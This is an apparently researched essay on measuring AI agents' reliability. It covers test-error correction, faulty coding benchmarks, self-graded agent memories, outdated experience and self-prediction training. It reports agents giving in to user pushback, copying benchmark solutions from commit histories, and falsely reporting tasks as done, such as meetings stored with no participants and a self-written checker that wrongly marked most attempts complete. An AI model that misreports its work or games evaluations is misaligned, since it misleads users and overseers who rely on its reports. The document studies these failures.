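The same procedure works for dispositions. Suppose the manager wants to know how often the agent gives up a correct diagnosis when a user objects. She defines the situation, logs every case of it, and uses a reviewer or a fixed rule to judge whether the agent gave in. If the agent gave in 12 times in 40, the measured rate is 30 per cent. She weighs the description's claim that the agent "holds its ground" by how accurate such claims have been in the past.

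The mixture of situations matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose the agent gives in to 10 per cent of polite objections and 50 per cent of angry ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would give in 30 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the objections from the company's users are polite, the rate in actual use would be 14 per cent. The manager should therefore record a rate for each kind of situation and weight it by how often that kind occurs in use.

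### Behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Some behaviours, such as deleting a customer's database, matter even if they are very rare. An agent that has completed 100 tasks without doing this has a measured rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

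| Trials without an event | 95 per cent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that deletes a database once in 1,000 tasks would complete 100 tasks without deleting one about 90 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 tasks, it would delete about ten. A reported rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials.

METR gives a similar figure, estimating that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The tasks must be diverse because 300 runs of a safe situation would not reveal an unusual one in which the agent fails. Scoring errors must also affect far fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 98 per cent of the time.

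The company can run fewer trials by focusing on situations where it expects the behaviour. Suppose the agent deletes a database only when the disk is full, and the disk is full in 2 per cent of tasks. If the agent deletes the database in 5 per cent of tests with a full disk, the overall rate is 5 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. A few hundred targeted tests could measure this roughly, but they would miss deletions with another cause.

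A reassuring description can't easily replace these trials. Before relying on the claim "never deletes a database", the company would need to know how often agents with similar descriptions have deleted one. Checking that even one of those agents had a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a deletion.

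## When an agent's own record misleads it

A company can log thousands of attempts and still misjudge its agent if the log contains wrong verdicts, leaves out failures, or predates changes to the agent. Adding more entries of the same kind narrows the margin of error around the estimate but leaves the estimate wrong.

### Correcting for wrong verdicts

Suppose the company's tests pass 60 per cent of the agent's repairs. Some of those repairs are wrong, and the tests have probably rejected some correct ones too. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of correct repairs that the tests pass, and *f* the share of wrong repairs that they pass. The observed pass rate, *q*, is then:

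*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

If *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.3, the true success rate is 0.3/0.65, or 46 per cent. If the agent gains a dollar for each contract it completes successfully and loses a dollar for each failure, it needs a success rate above 50 per cent to make money, so it should decline work that it would accept based on the raw pass rate.

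This correction is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' work. To estimate *s* and *f*, someone has to determine which repairs in a sample were actually correct. If the company measures *q* on 200 repairs, and *s* and *f* on 50 correct and 50 wrong ones, the corrected rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. The raw rate has a smaller margin, 7 points, but it is biased.

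*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together. If a reviewer approves 95 per cent of correct repairs and 80 per cent of wrong ones, each percentage point of error in *q* moves the estimate by nearly 7 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in customer transactions. When such a judge reports no defects, the true rate could still be anything.

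The values of *s* and *f* also depend on the repairs. Tests that catch most wrong repairs of ordinary bugs may miss most wrong repairs of concurrency bugs, and a new model may make subtler mistakes than the old one. The company should therefore check a fresh sample for each kind of task and after each major change to the agent.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

Professional benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or description. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Both faults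 cause correct work to fail, which lowers *s*. The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the faulty tasks found in the audit alone make up 16 per cent of it.

The audit also found evidence that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that it knew from the software's release notes. If a model passes a task because it remembers the solution, its code is correct, but the pass is poor evidence of how well it would fix new bugs.

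OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an independent audit's lower estimate that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. Most of the faults again cause tests to reject correct work, but some tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes, which raises *f*. The agents judged 4.1 per cent of tasks to have this fault, and the engineers 9.4 per cent.

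The best models had passed up to 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, but at most 73 per cent of the tasks were sound by the agents' count and at most 66 per cent by the engineers', so at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests can't explain all of those passes. The rest may be lucky guesses about unstated requirements or solutions the models already knew. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

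These faults also affect the evidence that agents are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues measured success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 70 per cent but passed 35 per cent. Suppose the tests rejected every solution to 30 per cent of the tasks and made no other mistakes. Then *s* would be 0.7 and *f* would be zero, so the true success rate would be 50 per cent. Its overconfidence would fall from 35 points to 20. Gemini's success rate would rise from 22 to 31 per cent, still far below the 99 per cent it predicted.

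Stricter tests reduce *f*, but they can also reduce *s*. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Of these, 47 had basic logic errors and 35 fixed only the main cases. But for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference solution and could reject valid alternatives. A company that tightens its tests should measure both *f* and *s* again.

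### Agents that grade their own work

Many memory systems have no outside tests to rely on. In ReasoningBank, for example, a model writes lessons after each task, following one instruction for successes and another for failures. In the version that Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) adapted for *Routed Continual Learning*, the same model first judges whether it succeeded. If it mistakes a failed attempt for a success, it then looks for a successful strategy in that attempt.

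The success rate in a log of such verdicts can be badly inflated. An agent that gets 35 per cent of its repairs right, but approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, would log a success rate of 85 per cent. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences of this inflation in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. According to Nakayashiki's (2026) summary in *Lessons from Luck*, self-assigned rewards inflate the value of wrong episodes in memory, and the agents then reuse those episodes.

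The simplest repair is to log an unchecked attempt as unknown, not as a success. If checking every attempt is too expensive, the company can check a random sample and estimate the success rate from that. The sample must be random, because checking only the attempts that look doubtful would miss mistakes the agent made confidently.

### One lucky or unlucky result

An agent can mislead itself by drawing a general rule from one attempt, even when its verdict on that attempt is correct. Suppose one tool has worked 202 times out of 240 and another 145 times out of 240. If the first tool then fails once, its success rate falls from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent. That is still far above the second tool's 60.4 per cent, so the agent should keep using the first tool.

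Nakayashiki gave 11 models choices like this in 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a failure regardless of which it used. A model then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and had to name the tool it would use first. The table shows how often it chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

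| Memory item | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, but the writer had to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| Lesson from a single instruction for both outcomes, which allowed "no change" | 3.1% |

The lesson written from the failure contained only information the model could already see in the log, yet it changed the model's choice in about one case in nine. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time with this lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

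Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have signalled a continuing fault. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and 4 in the rest. Nakayashiki also didn't test a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

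Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. One possible reason is that, after a failure, the writer is instructed to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which assumes that something about the run was at fault. In three example lessons, the model recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the reader applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

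An agent can reduce the influence of luck by adding each result to a count before it draws any lesson. It can also compare several attempts at the same task, as *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. Hippo looks for decisions that separate good attempts from bad ones, including attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons, and merges the resulting lessons with older ones. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5 to 88.5 per cent. A simpler system that kept adding lessons without merging them helped at first but ended up worse than no memory. Because Hippo changes several things at once, these results don't show how much comparing attempts contributes.

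### When the tools change

An entry that was correct when the agent made it can mislead the agent a month later. Xu, Yin and colleagues' *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an agent that has learned to schedule meetings by listing people under "attendees". The calendar service then renames this field "guests". The tool definition in the agent's context shows the new name, but the agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

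Xu and colleagues tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. Some agents completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. Others did only the second task.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
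| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

From incomplete documentation, an agent could learn that a task's priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. In such cases, valid experience helped a lot, and out-of-date experience was much worse than none. A self-model based on the old version would predict success every time, but the agent now succeeded in fewer than one task in four.

A self-graded record wouldn't reveal the change. With complete documentation, the agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 runs that failed after out-of-date experience. They had also largely stopped checking the documentation, searching it before their first write in at most 6 per cent of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. In a related test, agents with more experience did worse after a change, succeeding in 46 per cent of runs with one earlier task but 26 per cent with ten.

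Telling agents about the update raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised it to 99 per cent when the documentation was complete, but only from 23 to 25 per cent when it was incomplete. Asking agents to read back what the service had stored, and correct it if necessary, raised success to 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls.

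Researchers can miss this problem if they write an agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a read-back step, the success rate after a change was 88 per cent instead of 46. The agents copied the read-back step along with the outdated request, and then corrected their mistake. With the hand-written histories, out-of-date experience would seem to lower success by 11 percentage points instead of 54. A company should therefore test a memory system on records that its agents produced.

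The services in the experiment were artificial and accepted wrong requests without an error message. A service that rejected unknown fields would make many such changes obvious, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

### How much to discount old attempts

When an agent's model, tools or prompt changes, its old record describes a different configuration. The company can treat that record like any other description, giving it less weight the more similar changes have moved success rates in the past.

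Suppose the agent succeeded in 140 of 200 attempts before the company changed its model, and the shifts in its true success rate after earlier model changes had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The limited number of attempts contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/200, or about 0.001, and the model change adds 0.01, for a total of about 0.011. The 200 old attempts therefore count as only about 18 new ones, and even a million would count as only 20.

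If the agent then succeeds in 5 of its first 20 attempts with the new model, the estimate is 46 per cent. Without the discount it would be 66 per cent, and the agent would keep accepting contracts it should decline. The discount applies to old failures too, because a new model may easily fix bugs that the previous one could not.

An agent's past record may need a much smaller discount after a small prompt change than after a switch to a new model, and a new calendar tool probably doesn't affect how well the agent repairs bugs. If the company has no history of similar changes, it can rerun a random sample of old tasks under the new configuration and compare the results.

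### Easy tasks, missing failures and outside help

An agent's record can mislead it even when every entry is accurate. Suppose a company has 100 bugs, 60 easy and 40 hard, and the agent would fix 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. If it attempted them all, it would fix 56 per cent. It chooses to attempt every easy bug but only 10 hard ones, which gives 50 successes and 20 failures. Its memory then loses half of the failures, perhaps because it abandoned those attempts before the tests ran. Finally, an engineer helps it fix 4 of the remaining 10 by pointing out the faulty line. The record now shows 54 successes in 60 attempts, a success rate of 90 per cent.

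| What the record contains | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 bugs | 56 | 100 | 56% |
| Only the bugs it chose | 50 | 70 | 71% |
| The same, without half of the failures | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| The same, with 4 rescues counted as successes | 54 | 60 | 90% |

If the company knows which bugs are easy and has a complete log, it can correct for the agent's choices by weighting the success rates for easy and hard bugs by each group's share of all bugs. That gives 56 per cent again, but the estimate for hard bugs comes from only ten attempts and has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The weighting also fails if the agent picks the simplest bugs within each group. A better method is to assign the agent a random sample of the tasks it would have declined, in a setting where failures do little harm, because otherwise nobody learns whether it was right to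 decline them. Models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment had the same gap in their evidence, because they saw outcomes only for the contracts they accepted.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect on real robots. Its agents practised tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, and had to reset the scene themselves after each try. On four of the five tasks, practice stopped after ten successes in a row or after 12 hours. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, but only one of the resulting control programs then succeeded in all ten test scenes set up by a person, and two succeeded in only four. The agents' own resets rarely created hard starting positions. Claude Opus 5 had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of its 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

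Stopping after a good streak is a form of selection too. An agent with a constant success rate of 80 per cent would need about 42 attempts on average to succeed ten times in a row. The last ten entries in its record would then all be successes, although its success rate had not changed.

An agent that records only its successes can't calculate its success rate from that record, but the missing failures do less harm if it uses the record only as a guide to its work. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found that agents answered correctly 72.2 per cent of the time with lessons from successes, 71.0 per cent with lessons from failures, 73.2 per cent with both and 68.1 per cent without memory. The differences between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance.

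Some help is less visible than an engineer's hint. An agent that succeeds in 40 per cent of single attempts will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 78 per cent of the time, so a log that keeps only the best of three attempts nearly doubles its apparent success rate. An agent can also benefit from another agent's memory. In SEAR, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 46.9 per cent of a set of simulated robot tasks without a library of saved skills and notes, and 60.6 per cent with the library that Claude Opus 5 had written. Both figures are valid, but they apply to different configurations.

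### Lessons in place of results

Agents often save a lesson, such as "use the other tool first" or "this method works", instead of the results behind it. That lesson is a written description, and the agent may have had no more evidence for it than a developer who calls the agent an "expert software engineer". Once the record of the attempts is gone, a later session can't check the lesson.

Wang and colleagues traced one such lesson through a series of simulated robot tasks. The agent, running on Opus 5, had no outside judge, so it wrote its own program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on 16 attempts, including three failures in which the object hadn't moved. The program then classified 699 later attempts as successful, and 91 per cent of those classifications were wrong. In 637 attempts, the agent stopped without trying to grasp the object again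 because the program had marked the task as complete.

The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty checker reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap, since repeated runs in the study often had very different results. But the calibration was clearly too weak. The checker had correctly rejected three failures, which is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with passing up to 63 per cent of wrong attempts. And because all three failures were of the same kind, they gave no evidence of how the checker would handle objects that had moved to the wrong place.

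A false lesson can also make an agent underestimate itself. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, decided that its robot arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres. That was true with the gripper held vertically, but tilting it by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. The agent failed both test scenes that lay beyond its limit. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful tests on the real robots and found that in 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen. Such a belief is hard to correct, because an agent that never tries to reach further will never record a success there.

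Agents can still benefit from saving lessons. In SEAR, the library raised success by an average of 12 points where a model succeeded 30 to 80 per cent of the time without it. The most reusable parts were general routines, such as code for gripping objects, which the agent tested again whenever it used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's own library contained mostly directions for locating particular objects, and the model's score on the hardest set of tasks fell from 46.9 to 42.4 per cent when it used the library.

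### What a record entry needs

An entry should contain enough information for someone else to detect these errors. The company should create one whenever it offers the agent a task, including tasks the agent declines or abandons. The table lists the minimum an entry should contain, with an example for one concurrency bug.

| Content | Example | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The task, its kind and how the agent got it | Concurrency bug, assigned at random | Selection of easy tasks |
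| The configuration and date | Model version, prompt, memory, tool versions, time limit | Out-of-date attempts |
| The forecast made before the start | 55 per cent | Hindsight |
| The trajectory of every attempt | Two failed attempts, then a third that passed | Luck and missing failures |
| Any help | An engineer named the faulty file | Success that wasn't the agent's own |
| The outcome and who or what decided it | Passed the company's tests, no human review | Self-awarded success |
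| The known error rates of that check | *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.3 | Wrong verdicts |

Lessons belong in a separate file, with links to the entries that support or contradict them. The memory system in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* partly does this by storing each lesson with a summary of the evidence, the situations where it applies, a confidence rating and a reference to the task it came from. But the model writes the confidence rating itself, without seeing the correct answers, so a count of checked results would be better. Instead of "the arm can't reach beyond 0.49 metres", the agent might write "failed in all 6 attempts beyond 0.49 metres with a vertical gripper; never tried with a tilted one". The agent could then see what to try next in a later session.

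## Training a model on its own record

Once a company has a reliable record of its agent's attempts, it can keep the record in a file, so that the agent or a separate program can look up relevant entries before each forecast. Or it can finetune the model on the record, so that the model learns to state its own success rates and habits without reading anything. Unlike lookup, finetuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Those weights also produce the agent's behaviour, so an agent that has learned to report how it used to behave may no longer behave that way.

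### A moving target

Suppose the agent gives up a correct diagnosis in 40 per cent of cases when a user objects. The company finetunes it to report this figure, then measures its behaviour again and finds that it now does so in only 30 per cent of cases. The agent still reports 40 per cent, as it was trained to, so its answer is wrong by 10 points. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* describes the same problem and lists three responses: measure the behaviour continually during training, measure it again from time to time, or keep the original labels and hope that the behaviour doesn't change much.

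Repeated measurement and training form a loop. Let *M*₀ be the original model, *B*(*M*) the measured behaviour of a model *M*, and *F*(*M*₀, *B*) the model that results from finetuning *M*₀ to report behaviour *B*. Each round then produces a new model:

*M*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*M*₀, *B*(*M*ₖ))

The first round trains the original model on the record of its own behaviour. The second round measures the resulting model's behaviour and trains a fresh copy of the original on those measurements. The loop settles when another round no longer changes the behaviour, so that *B*(*M*ₖ₊₁) = *B*(*M*ₖ), and the new model behaves as it has learned to report.

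Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the figures in the training data affect behaviour. The table shows three invented agents. Each cell gives the rate the agent learns to report, then its actual rate after that round of training.

| Actual rate after learning to report *r* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, whatever *r* is | 40, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| 20 + *r*/4 | 40, 30 | 30, 27.5 | 27.5, 26.9 |
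| 78 − 1.2*r* | 40, 30 | 30, 42 | 42, 27.6 |

The first agent's report is right after two rounds. The second agent's error shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and its rate approaches 26.7 per cent. The third agent's actual rate changes by more than its reported rate, so its error grows. For rules like these, the loop settles if a one-point change in the reported rate changes the actual rate by less than one point. All three agents moved by 10 points in the first round, so the size of the first shift doesn't predict whether the loop will settle.

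Starting each round from the original model also matters. Suppose training lowers the rate by 10 points regardless of the figures in the data. If the company kept training the latest model instead, the actual rate would fall from 40 to 30, 20 and then 10 per cent, and every report would be 10 points too high.

In practice, the loop can only settle to within measurement error. If the company measures a rate of about 30 per cent on 200 cases, the standard error is about 3 points, so the company can't tell whether a smaller gap remains. An agent can also settle on an accurate report of bad behaviour, such as giving in to more than a quarter of users who are wrong.

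### One round on four models

Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round on each of four models, using questions from 151 categories that didn't overlap with their nine evaluations. Affirming a behaviour means answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. For example, a model might affirm a wish for power 60 per cent of the time when that means saying "yes", but only 35 per cent when it means saying "no". The difference, 25 points, is its acquiescence gap. Models' overall rates of agreement are similar, but their gaps are barely related, so a model can't predict its own gap well from general knowledge of AI systems.

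Blandfort and Pawar showed a model several questions of one kind and trained it to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate of "yes" answers. They then tested whether the model's predictions of its gap correlated with its behaviour on 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Before training | After ("tuned self") | After ("tuned vs. target") | Shift in behaviour |
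|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.463 | +0.934 | +0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.762 | +0.851 | +0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.761 | +0.949 | +0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | +0.719 | +0.713 | 0.042 |

The two middle columns are hard to interpret. As labelled, the first compares the trained model's predictions with its own new behaviour, and the second seems to compare them with the old behaviour it trained on. On this reading, the trained Llama predicts its new behaviour better than its old, but Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it used to be. Swapping the labels would resolve this conflict for Llama but create the same one for Qwen.

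Two conclusions hold whether or not the labels are swapped. Every model learned to predict itself better, since even the lower of its two later figures is well above its starting point. The two figures also differ more for models whose behaviour changed more: by less than 0.01 for DeepSeek and Gemma, 0.10 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama. The paper's caption instead claims that predictions get closer to the training target when behaviour changes less. DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern, because its behaviour changed least but its correlation with the target is the lowest of the four.

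Gemma's behaviour shifted by about 5 percentage points, so its reports would be fairly accurate even if the company stopped after one round. Llama's shifted by about 27 points. Blandfort and Pawar didn't run a second round, which might have corrected most of the resulting error or made it worse.

### More self-knowledge or more typical behaviour

A model's self-reports can become more accurate even if it learns nothing about itself. If they describe AI assistants in general and training makes the model's behaviour more typical of them, the same reports become more accurate. The cross-model mean reveals this effect, because it can become more accurate only if the model's behaviour changes. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtracted its improvement from the improvement in self-reports.

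On the demographic-bias test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after it trained on its own rates. The correlation for the cross-model mean rose by 0.12, so 0.29 of the gain was specific to Gemma. The model-specific gains for the other three models were 0.07 to 0.14.

Those smaller remainders are weak evidence of self-knowledge. DeepSeek's remainder was 0.14, but its self-reports improved by only 0.04. Most of the remainder arose because the cross-model mean became a worse guide to DeepSeek's behaviour. In the paper's full comparison, Blandfort and Pawar left out Llama and Qwen on this test because the two models' behaviour was too noisy to score.

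They also tried a training set in which the correct answer was the model's difference from a typical model, such as "−17". This forced the model to learn only what was specific to itself. Gemma's remainder on the demographic-bias test rose to 0.40, but DeepSeek's was −0.04.

None of this training broadly improved the models' self-reports. After training on rates, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from +0.03 to +0.07 for Gemma and from +0.06 to +0.08 for Llama, averaged over the evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar could score. Gemma got worse at predicting when it would give in to pushback, with its correlation falling from −0.11 to −0.34.

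### Single responses and general habits

A third training set used Binder and colleagues' method and contained 30,000 questions about single responses. The table shows how often the models predicted correctly on new categories, and how well their reports of general tendencies correlated with their behaviour.

| Model | Single responses, before and after | Reports of tendencies, before and after |
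|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | +0.18, +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | +0.13, +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | +0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | +0.02, +0.04 |

Llama started barely above the 38 to 43 per cent accuracy it would have achieved by always guessing the most common answer. After training, it could predict nearly three in four of its responses but was no better at describing its tendencies. An agent that has learned to predict its reply to one angry customer may therefore still be unable to report accurately how often it gives in to angry customers.

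Training on rates did improve predictions of rates on the same kind of question, so models can learn something about their tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training helps only with predictions at the same level of generality as the training data. This may be because a forward pass contains information about the next response but not about rates, so a model has to memorise a rate for each kind of situation.

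They suggest a test that needs no access to activations. Researchers could show a model all the items in one condition together and ask for its overall rate, then ask about each item separately and average the answers. If the difficulty is in combining many cases, the average should predict the actual rate better than the model's single overall estimate.

### Nine kinds of question about oneself

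Zeng and colleagues trained models on a wider range of questions. Their benchmark has nine tasks, five of which involve changes to a prompt. In these five, a model has to predict whether an edit would change its answer, estimate the probability of a change, choose which of three edits is most likely to change its answer, identify which part of a prompt affects its answer most, or write an edit that would change its answer. In the other four, it predicts its full output, its chance of being correct, the confidence it would state, or how often its output would have a certain feature.

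In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked beforehand, both had predicted that they would rely on the stated relation between the weights and that the note wouldn't change their answer.

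Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason, and it was correct, since Opus changed its answer in only three of ten attempts. All three models described how a sensible solver would treat the note, but only Opus usually behaved that way. Its correct prediction is poor evidence that it had a more accurate self-model than the others.

The best of 18 models had an average skill of 0.147 over the base rate, out of a maximum of 1. Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three models on self-prediction questions from about 100 other datasets.

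| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share of raw gain from better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | 38% |

The rest of the gain came from answering in the required format more often, since the benchmark gives unreadable answers the worst score. Llama and GPT-OSS improved most overall, but more than half of their improvement came from better formatting.

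The average skill also depends heavily on two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit. The base-rate predictor can't write text, so it scores zero on both, and any partial success counts as skill. On the other seven tasks, all three trained models averaged almost exactly zero skill, which means they did no better on average than a predictor based only on their usual behaviour. For Llama, this was still an improvement from −0.10. The most relevant of these seven tasks to the coding contract is predicting whether an answer will be correct, where skill after training was 0.03 for Llama, 0.00 for Qwen and −0.04 for GPT-OSS.

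Training on one task often helped with others, but only under reinforcement learning. When Zeng and colleagues trained models by example to predict how likely an edit was to change their answer, average skill across the nine tasks fell from −0.007 to −0.069 for Llama and from +0.108 to −0.019 for Qwen. Reinforcement learning on the same task instead raised average skill to +0.070 for Llama and +0.129 for Qwen. The models trained by example often produced gibberish on unfamiliar tasks, so their low scores may reflect lost flexibility more than lost self-knowledge.

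They also built a training set from longer conversations in which models used tools. A model had to predict the score, from 1 to 10, that a judge would give its behaviour after a change partway through the conversation. Training on this set alone improved average skill on the nine tasks for Llama and GPT-OSS but reduced it for Qwen. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an agent's work, although the final test used single questions.

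The trained models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour. Qwen predicted how edits would affect Llama's answers better than Llama did. But when Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen with GPT-OSS, each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did (0.129 versus 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour, and 0.125 versus 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). General ability seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is predicting its own behaviour.

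Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the models' performance was limited by outdated labels, which were based on behaviour measured before training. They measured the behaviour again at intervals and corrected the labels. When Llama learned by example, with its own sample responses included in the training text, these updates lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.731 to between 0.718 and 0.725, and added 25 to 60 per cent to the training time. With reinforcement learning, the AUROC fell from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665.

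They attribute the first result to the model's behaviour barely changing during their short training runs. This wouldn't explain why new labels made reinforcement learning worse. Still, the experiments suggest that out-of-date labels aren't always a serious problem, at least for predicting the effect of edits after light training. The experiments don't show that Llama would have been safe to leave alone after the 27-point shift that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

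### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can avoid old labels altogether by scoring a model's confidence against the answer it has just given. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for question answering and mathematics. Usually, a model gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so it loses nothing by guessing with great confidence. They asked the model to state a probability *q* that its answer was right, and gave it this reward:

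reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*.

With *q* = *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 35 per cent chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.12 when the model states 35 per cent and −0.18 when it states 90 per cent.

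Some proper scoring rules would not preserve the incentive to answer correctly. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that accurately reports a 30 per cent chance of being right would lose about 0.31 on average. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always find the answer. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

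| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets (points) | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward greatly reduced overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. It also made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling its forecasts afterwards couldn't have done. Some of the improvement carried over to six other datasets, although the calibration error there was still large, at 21 points. On HotpotQA itself, the separate judge did nearly as well, so a company could get much of the benefit without changing its agent. In mathematics, the reward reduced the calibration error from 26 to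 10 points.

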